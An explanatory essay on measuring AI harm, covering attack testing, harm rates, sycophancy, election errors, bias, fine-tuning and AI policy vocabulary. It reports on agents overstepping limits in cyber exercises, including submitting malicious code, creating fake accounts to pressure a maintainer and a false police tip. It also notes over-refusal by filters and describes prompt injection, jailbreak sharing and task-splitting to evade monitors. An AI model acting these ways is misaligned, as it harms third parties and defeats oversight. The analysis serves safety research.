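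A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning people to groups by chance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks from one biology workflow. One group had the internet and the other had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, and nobody helped them in the laboratory. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measures what an attacker would gain after getting past them.

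Trials like this are slow and expensive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices only on computer-based tasks, from multiple-choice questions to coding. Such a study is easier to repeat with each new model, but it leaves out the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

### Putting cost and gain together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar form for misalignment, with numbered claims such as "Threat modeling is sufficient". A safety case for a misuse safeguard would need figures for both cost and gain:

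Extra successes = people who try × share who get past the safeguard × rise in each one's chance of success

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for some serious crime. The safeguard stops all but 2% of them, and for those who get through, the model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected number of extra successes is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. If one person finds a working jailbreak and posts it online, and all 1,000 people use it, the expected number rises to two a year, even though finding the jailbreak takes as much effort as before.

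The sharing of jailbreaks is the most serious problem for measures of attacker effort. FAR.AI found that the parts of some working jailbreaks were on public forums and code sites, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Crowds cause a similar problem. Suppose a novice needs 700 hours on average to find a jailbreak, with the same small chance of success in every hour. If 1,000 novices each try for one hour, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. Automated tools reduce the effort further because they can keep trying long after a person would get bored.

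There are reasonable arguments for measuring how much effort misuse takes. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did, so seven expert hours probably understates the time most people working alone would need. Companies can also ban users and block a jailbreak once they know about it, although they can't repair an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The institute also values delay because safeguards on the most capable systems can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. These arguments justify spending money on safeguards, but the seven-hour figure still doesn't estimate how many people will succeed.

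The gain is just as hard to measure because the baseline keeps changing. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, and each of five successive models adds three percentage points. A developer who compares each model with the one before it will report a small gain every time, even though the success rate climbs to 20%. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, calls the choice of baseline an open question. Researchers can report both a comparison with a fixed set of older tools, which measures how much risk AI has added in total, and a comparison with whatever is available now, which measures how much difference one release makes.

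The choice had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the order was based on a report of a narrow jailbreak, and replied that the capability in the report was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and if every developer can excuse its own model by pointing to its competitors' models, no developer is responsible for the combined risk.

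Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks used in cyber attacks that covers both the effort an attack takes and what the attacker gains. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and measures how much a jailbreak adds to public tools, how broadly it does so, how easily an attacker could turn it into a weapon, and how easily someone could discover it. A shared scale could also help bug bounties. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that companies dispute the severity of what outsiders report and decide alone when to fix it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the scores that security teams use to decide which software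 flaws to fix first.

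## Risks that each framing fails to count

Severity scales for jailbreaks apply only when somebody has attacked a model. A chatbot can also hurt people who use it as its developer intended, and an attack success rate doesn't count that harm. The harm rate in ordinary use misses other risks, mostly those involving people who plan ahead.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company came to release it.

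During training, the model writes answers and receives a score that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran fixed sets of test questions, had experts talk to the model, ran safety tests and tried the update on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users seemed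 to like it.

The attacker-centred framing explains only part of this failure. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan isn't attacking anything, so a test built around malicious users would not detect excessive praise. But OpenAI had also measured ordinary use, and those results looked good too. The trial counted approval, and people who enjoy flattery will approve of it. Researchers can find this harm in ordinary conversations only if they look for it specifically.

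Research on models that cause harm by themselves can also leave out sycophancy. In a pilot risk report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic considered whether a model's own actions could contribute to a catastrophe. It excluded sycophancy and cases in which people deliberately cause the harm. That was a reasonable limit for one report, but a company that had only this report and a set of misuse tests would not have assessed sycophancy.

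### Users in distress

OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025 it published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, along with test results for a new version of GPT-5.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
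| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable answers on hard test cases, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers on hard test cases, new GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in unacceptable answers in real traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The test results in the first column cover mental health conversations more broadly.)

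Out of every million people who use ChatGPT in a week, an estimated 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1,500 seem unusually attached to the chatbot. Some users belong to more than one group.

These rates measure distress, not how often ChatGPT made anyone worse. A person may have been ill already and received a good answer. Calculating a harm rate would also require knowing the share of these conversations in which the answer fell short. OpenAI reported how much that share had fallen in real traffic, but not what it was before or after.

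Even the rates of distress are hard to measure because conversations that show it are so rare. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 messages, and only about 8% of those will be real cases. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

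Threat models fit conversations with suicidal users badly. A suicidal user who keeps asking for instructions is trying to get round a safeguard, as an attacker would, but is also the person the safeguard protects. Refusing to give the instructions is only part of a good answer. OpenAI also wants the model to recognise the distress and direct the user to a crisis line. A judge that checks only whether the model refused would not measure either.

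### Wrong answers to sincere questions

In the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters ask. Its founder describes the interim results in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took their questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

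In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The more serious errors, in 5.9% of answers, could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers contained outdated or false information, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

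OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Katie McQue reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), that part of the test had used Anthropic's developer interface. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there, while the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Anthropic's objection matters because the rate is supposed to describe what a voter would see.

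The figures come closer to a harm rate in ordinary use than most published tests do, but they don't quite measure one. People may phrase a question to a chatbot differently from a Google search, and the sample doesn't show how many voters would have checked the answer elsewhere. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a different study, which found in September that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That is more than twice the October figure, but the October test counted outdated or wrong answers, and an incomplete answer may contain no false statement.

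These errors can all happen without an attacker. A company could stop every attempt to make its chatbot write election propaganda, and the chatbot could still tell people the wrong day to vote.

### Unequal treatment

The voting test also found a gap between languages. Gardner reports that 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Most attack tests count a refusal as a success for the safeguard, even though it fails someone who wants to know where to vote.

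Bias of this kind often appears only when researchers compare answers. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matched texts in African American English and standard American English. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the speakers of African American English. Each suggestion might look harmless to a judge that scores one answer at a time, whether for toxic words or for signs of a successful attack.

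A red team can look for bias, as Perez and colleagues did when they tested how a chatbot discussed different groups. But a search for the worst answer doesn't measure an average difference between groups. Suppose a hiring assistant recommends 60% of applicants from one group and 54% of equally qualified applicants from another. No single recommendation proves bias, and there may be no input that makes the assistant fail badly. The researcher has to compare many ordinary cases, a task well suited to the accident framing. Whether researchers do this depends partly on priorities, and the UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it would no longer focus on bias.

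### What a harm rate leaves out

A harm rate depends on how people currently use a model, so it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a service answers ten million prompts a day and ten of the answers are harmful. Somebody then posts a working trigger online, and the next day 1,000 people each use it five times. The service now produces about 5,010 harmful answers a day, roughly 500 times as many.

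Prompt injection makes it harder to decide what to sample. A user may innocently ask an assistant to summarise a web page and receive an accurate summary, while hidden text on the page causes the assistant to send a private file to a stranger. A researcher who collects only users' messages and the model's replies would miss this harm. Even a full record of the assistant's actions would contain no such cases if nobody had planted hidden text yet.

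People can also divide a harmful project into requests that look harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. They had split the work into small tasks and concealed what the tasks were for. If a judge finds nothing wrong with any of the 40 requests in such a project, the company counts 40 safe answers and its measured harm rate falls.

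Attack tests that score single answers have the same weakness as tests based on the accident framing, because both measure one answer at a time while the harm comes from the whole project. A company can instead look for patterns across an account, as security staff look for unusual activity on a network. But many harmless projects also consist of small technical tasks, so the company will need some evidence of purpose before it acts.

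### Customers who weaken refusals by accident

Many companies adapt a language model to their work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi, who later led the comparison of safety and security described at the start, tested models with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The team's paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals.

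One of the training sets was Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. After training on it, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harm rating to 31.8% of the requests, up from 5.5%. For a small Llama 2 chatbot, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The team also showed that people could remove refusals far more thoroughly if they did it on purpose, but a well-meaning customer might choose data like Alpaca.

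The customer in this case isn't an attacker. The harm rate may not reveal the problem either, because a firm that uses its adapted model to sort invoices may never receive a dangerous request. The developer's safety results remain correct for the original model, which the firm no longer uses. The weakness matters when somebody asks for something harmful, and that person may not need a jailbreak.

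Qi's team gave a partial explanation the following year in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so further training can undo it fairly easily. The team preserved more of the refusals by limiting how much fine-tuning could change those first tokens. These experiments used older models, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones. As a simple precaution, anyone who fine-tunes a model can rerun the same safety tests afterwards, including those for over-refusal.

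### Agents that went beyond their task

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or filling in web forms. In 2026, agents took harmful actions on real systems without being asked to.

The most serious published case occurred in July, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Researchers gave agents a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and turned some safety filters off to measure what the models could do for someone who misused them. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.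 UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The average is about 8%, but the rate differs greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the two organisations count in the same way, only one of the other 79 runs included such actions.

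The episode would have looked to the maintainer like any other attack. But no person wanted to harm the project, so the usual parts of a threat model don't describe anyone involved. The behavior was unintended and harmful, which makes it an accident by Amodei and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't fit how researchers later measured accidents, by counting harmful text over a fixed set of prompts.

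The model's beliefs about whether its targets were real complicate the matter further. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the institute replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

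A developer might dismiss bad behavior in a test because the model believed it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence anyway. Their advice seems right because the model's reasons for that belief were poor, and a model that can reach it on such poor grounds in a test might do the same in real use.

### How often agents do this

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. In each one, Claude was working on a cybersecurity exercise and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet.

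The rate of these incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Neither rate can be used to predict what an agent would do if a customer gave it a similar exercise with a live connection. In the British test, Mythos 5 went too far about one time in five.

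Anthropic considered this behavior "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It noted that the models never stopped trying to solve their exercises and that some tried to abandon the task. But Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real.

A month later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on other cases, some of which did not involve a hacking exercise. It describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and using a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and their effects on the world minimal.

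Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers a July case in which a small Claude model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, though nobody had asked for a tip or anything else related to crime. Cases like this somewhat weaken the reassurance about ordinary use, at least for milder misconduct, but they don't contradict it for serious attacks.

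Some Anthropic researchers now collect case studies of agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic hopes developers will use these cases to measure similar failures. In this work, the researchers use "threat model" in the sense alignment researchers prefer, where the model itself is the source of harm.

### What recent system cards test

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers both harms that require a person trying to cause them and harms that don't. The table sorts some of the card's areas into these two groups.

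| Area | Does somebody have to intend the harm? |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| Cyber capabilities and jailbreaks | Yes, for the misuse that the safeguards should block |
| Requests that touch on the usage policy | Sometimes |
| User wellbeing | No |
| Bias | No |
| Alignment | No, the concern is the model's own conduct |
| Automated AI research | No, the concern is how far the model speeds up AI development |

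The card for the next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has sections on biological threats, cyber, alignment risk, and safeguards and harmlessness. The part on agents has separate sections on malicious influence campaigns, where the attacker is the user, and prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party.

So at least one leading developer's documents still include tests that assume no attacker. The list of areas doesn't show how much work went into each, since one heading may cover a single test and another thousands of prompts. It also doesn't show how much each result affects a release. In the September card, strict biological safeguards on the public version accompanied the finding that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. By contrast, according to OpenAI's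 account of the flattering update, the company had previously used tests for false statements and deception mostly to track progress, and seldom to block a launch directly.

In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the disclosures about agent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card also reports that the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 still block some of ordinary users' harmless work. They do so less often than the filters on Fable 5 did at launch, but more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

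### Can either kind of test cover the other's gaps?

Defenders of attack testing can argue, with some evidence, that it also exposes faults that ordinary users meet. Perez and colleagues' automated red team asked a chatbot well-formed questions and found that it gave out real people's phone numbers as its own, which could happen to anyone who asked. The British cybersecurity exercise, which was meant to measure misuse, led to the discovery that agents would go beyond their instructions without being urged to.

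But the score in that exercise only recorded whether an agent retrieved the protected data. UK AISI learned of the incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. The discovery supports running demanding tests and monitoring them closely more than it supports relying on attack success rates. OpenAI's safety tests before the flattering update focused on malicious users and didn't catch the problem. A proper test of the claim would compare, across many releases, the faults that red teams find beforehand with the complaints that users make afterwards.

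A similar defence of the accident framing is that researchers can widen a rate-based test to include rare and difficult cases. OpenAI did this for users in distress by choosing test conversations that were especially likely to draw bad answers, and it cautions that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI was looking for weak spots, as an attacker would, although the people in the conversations aren't trying to make the model fail.

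Answers improved on both the hard cases and real traffic, which is evidence that such a test can be useful, but the amounts differed. Unacceptable answers about mental health fell by 89% on the hard cases, from 73% to 8%, and by an estimated 65% in traffic. The reductions were 94% and 80% for emotional reliance, and 61% and 65% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI wrote the definitions of an acceptable answer, trained the model to meet them and used them to grade the results, so some of the gain may reflect its own standards. As a partial check, outside clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o, and they agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their judgements.

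Someone has to identify a harm before a test can cover it, and then has to take the result into account. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 update, but they had no release test for it. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025.

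## How governments took up the vocabulary of security

Security vocabulary reached AI policy several years before ChatGPT. In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks, companies and campaign groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They wrote about intentional harm, and described AI safety as a neighbouring field that dealt with unintended harm. They thought writers on AI and society had until then paid more attention to unintentional problems such as algorithmic bias.

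Brundage and colleagues sorted threats into digital, physical and political ones, such as automated scam emails, drone attacks and targeted propaganda. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. They left out accidents, unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. The report recommended that AI researchers borrow practices from computer security, including red teaming and reporting flaws privately, but it didn't require any testing.

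Some researchers worked on both accidents and attacks. Dario Amodei was first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and Jacob Steinhardt was a co-author. Both were also among the 26 authors of the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023 Steinhardt co-wrote *Jailbroken*, one of the papers that brought attack testing to chatbots.

### Three tiers of attacker

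In February 2019, a year after the malicious use report, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, citing the risk of misuse. It published the largest nine months later. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

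"Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models", OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, ranked possible attackers by skill and resources. The lowest tier covered people with little skill who might be ideologically motivated or merely curious, such as the users who provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The middle tier covered programmers able to build a harmful product, such as a spam tool. The top tier covered well-funded groups with long-term aims, including government-sponsored groups.

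OpenAI monitored online forums for signs that people planned to misuse GPT-2, rather than measuring how often attacks on the model succeeded. It found some discussion but little skill and no large-scale misuse. Monitoring gives evidence about how many people try to misuse a model, which an attack success rate leaves out. But, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, it gives little evidence about the most skilled groups, because those groups don't plan in public. OpenAI and its partners also studied bias in GPT-2's writing and whether readers could detect machine-written text, so OpenAI still considered harm without an attacker when deciding on the release.

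### What a US order meant by red teaming

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It said red teams usually use "adversarial methods" to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations of the system and risks from misuse.

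Only the last of these examples requires somebody who wants to cause harm. The order therefore took red teaming, a method from security, and applied it to harms that researchers had mostly studied as accidents. Red teaming can draw out a racist sentence, but it is poorly suited to measuring unequal treatment, as the earlier hiring example showed.

The order's reporting requirement was narrower than its definition of red teaming. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red teaming, and developers of the most powerful models to report their results to the government. Until the guidelines existed, developers had to include any red-team results on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.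 The list did not include discriminatory outputs, and the order dealt with discrimination mainly as a civil rights issue.

The term "dual-use foundation models" covered large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included a model that substantially helps non-experts make a chemical or biological weapon, and one that evades human control through deception, which doesn't require an attacker. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. This cautious rule is sensible if somebody will eventually get past the safeguards, but it also means that better safeguards would not have taken a model out of the category.

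President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### Four areas at the UK institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined "AI safety" very broadly, as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental". "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. Under these definitions, a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning is a safety problem rather than a security problem.

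The institute expected its first evaluations to cover four areas.

| Area | What the institute planned to examine | Does somebody have to intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, weapons and disinformation | Yes |
| Societal impacts | Bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological effects, effects on democracy | Usually not |
| System safety and security | How well safeguards withstand attack | Yes |
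| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-copying, resisting intervention | No |

The areas also needed different kinds of evidence. The UK government proposed testing safeguards by attacking whole systems, using automated attacks or ones devised by people. It suggested assessing societal impacts partly through usage data and incident reports gathered after a model's release. Such evidence would have brought the institute closer to measuring harm in ordinary use than any test before release could.

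The institute could not declare a system safe or forbid its release, and it depended on companies for access to their models. Three years later it still has no legal power to make companies share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

### Adversarial testing becomes a legal duty

The European Union went further in its AI Act of 2024. The law places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". An annex gives red teaming as an example of such testing.

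The method comes from security, as in the American order, but not all of the harms involve attackers. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Providers have a separate duty to protect the model against cyberattack.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its "Safety and Security" chapter requires every signatory it covers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final version dropped it from the required list. Signatories must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

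The chapter classes making a model refuse dangerous requests, even under a jailbreak, as a safety measure, and protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access as a security measure. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, so they would class a jailbreak as a security problem.

### Britain changes one word

On February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would concentrate on. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

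The press release didn't mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government also had to consider risks "from the models themselves". He added that his department was dealing with bias through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

The new name does not fit the government's 2023 definition of "AI security", which meant protecting the AI system. In the new name, "security" refers to protecting the country and its citizens. It covers fraud and weapons development, which are attacks on people in which the AI system may work exactly as the criminal wants. The government had earlier used "safety" for much of what it now called security, so the institute could have taken the new name without changing any of its tests.

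The institute's change of name would also be difficult to express in Chinese without extra words, because *anquan* means both safety and security. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a framework under the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists bias and discrimination alongside adversarial attacks among the risks from models and algorithms. Chinese speakers can still distinguish safety from security, but the word *anquan* in a body's name doesn't reliably show which one it studies.

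### The United States drops "safety"

The American counterpart of the British institute dropped the word "safety" from its name on June 3, 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security", but he also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". He evidently objected to how his predecessors had used the term "national security".

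The center's tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Researchers can also demonstrate bias, so the list seems to reflect which demonstrable harms the government wanted to measure.

The statement also introduced the company or state that made a model as a possible attacker, with the model's users as the possible victims. It said the center would look for hidden weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in AI systems from adversary countries. Jailbreak tests and measurements of how often ordinary use causes harm are not designed to find a hidden backdoor, which might operate only when its maker sends a particular signal.

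American testing for national security began before the institute was renamed and the administration changed. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its subjects included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, and its members would carry out joint red-teaming exercises. The taskforce continued after both changes and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the new center as continuing the institute's core mission.

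### A voluntary framework and another new name

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models discussed earlier. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

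Someone who read only the order would therefore have underestimated the government's power over a release. The tests are even harder for outsiders to judge. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

The vocabulary changed again in September 2026, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that agencies were to use "SI" in official communications. In November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI could be the cause. He replied, "We call it 'SI' around here."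 Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

NIST's testing center adopted the new term and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its stated work stayed the same. Its six published tasks match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the three "demonstrable risks" are unchanged. NIST lists a draft guide to evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift" among the center's recent publications, open for comment until February 2027.

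### "Safety" returns to British speeches

By the autumn of 2026, British ministers were again making prominent use of the older word, "safety". In a speech on October 12, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI began his discussion of risk with social harms. He mentioned sexual images made without consent and a ban on social media for under-16s, and called the safety of the public a "non-negotiable priority".

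The AI Security Institute published its own priorities the same day. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warned that risks were now arising earlier, while companies were still developing their models. A test just before release may come too late for such risks. The institute said it wanted to help the industry develop good practice, not to impose requirements.

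On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on "AI safety" to be known as the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
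- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the last guardrail mentions an attacker. Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The institute had briefed him in a letter. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

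Security remained part of the government's case. Burnham spoke about a recent cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry, which he suspected AI tools had made possible. The government announced a further £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. The body at the center of his plan for AI safety is still called the AI Security Institute.

### Did the institute's work narrow?

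Ministers presented the British renaming as a clarification. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start" had been on security. The founding paper partly supports these claims. It put dual-use capabilities first among the four areas, included security in the institute's scope and set out plans to test safeguards by attacking them.

But the same paper had committed the institute to evaluating biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and had suggested research on detecting bias in training data. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from its own institute's scope, which might leave a range of harms unaddressed. Kyle's assurance is consistent with that cut only if the government's institute was already doing little work on bias by early 2025.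 That is possible, since the founding paper described what the institute intended to do, but it would mean the institute had started narrowing its work before its name changed.

The AI Security Institute now gives seven examples of its research areas. Two of them, cyber misuse and safeguards, clearly involve attackers. Three concern the model's own behavior. Alignment covers whether systems behave as intended, control covers how people can oversee systems that don't, and autonomy covers abilities such as self-copying and evading control. The other two are human influence, which includes AI's ability to change people's views and reduce their autonomy, and society's resilience as AI spreads through important sectors.

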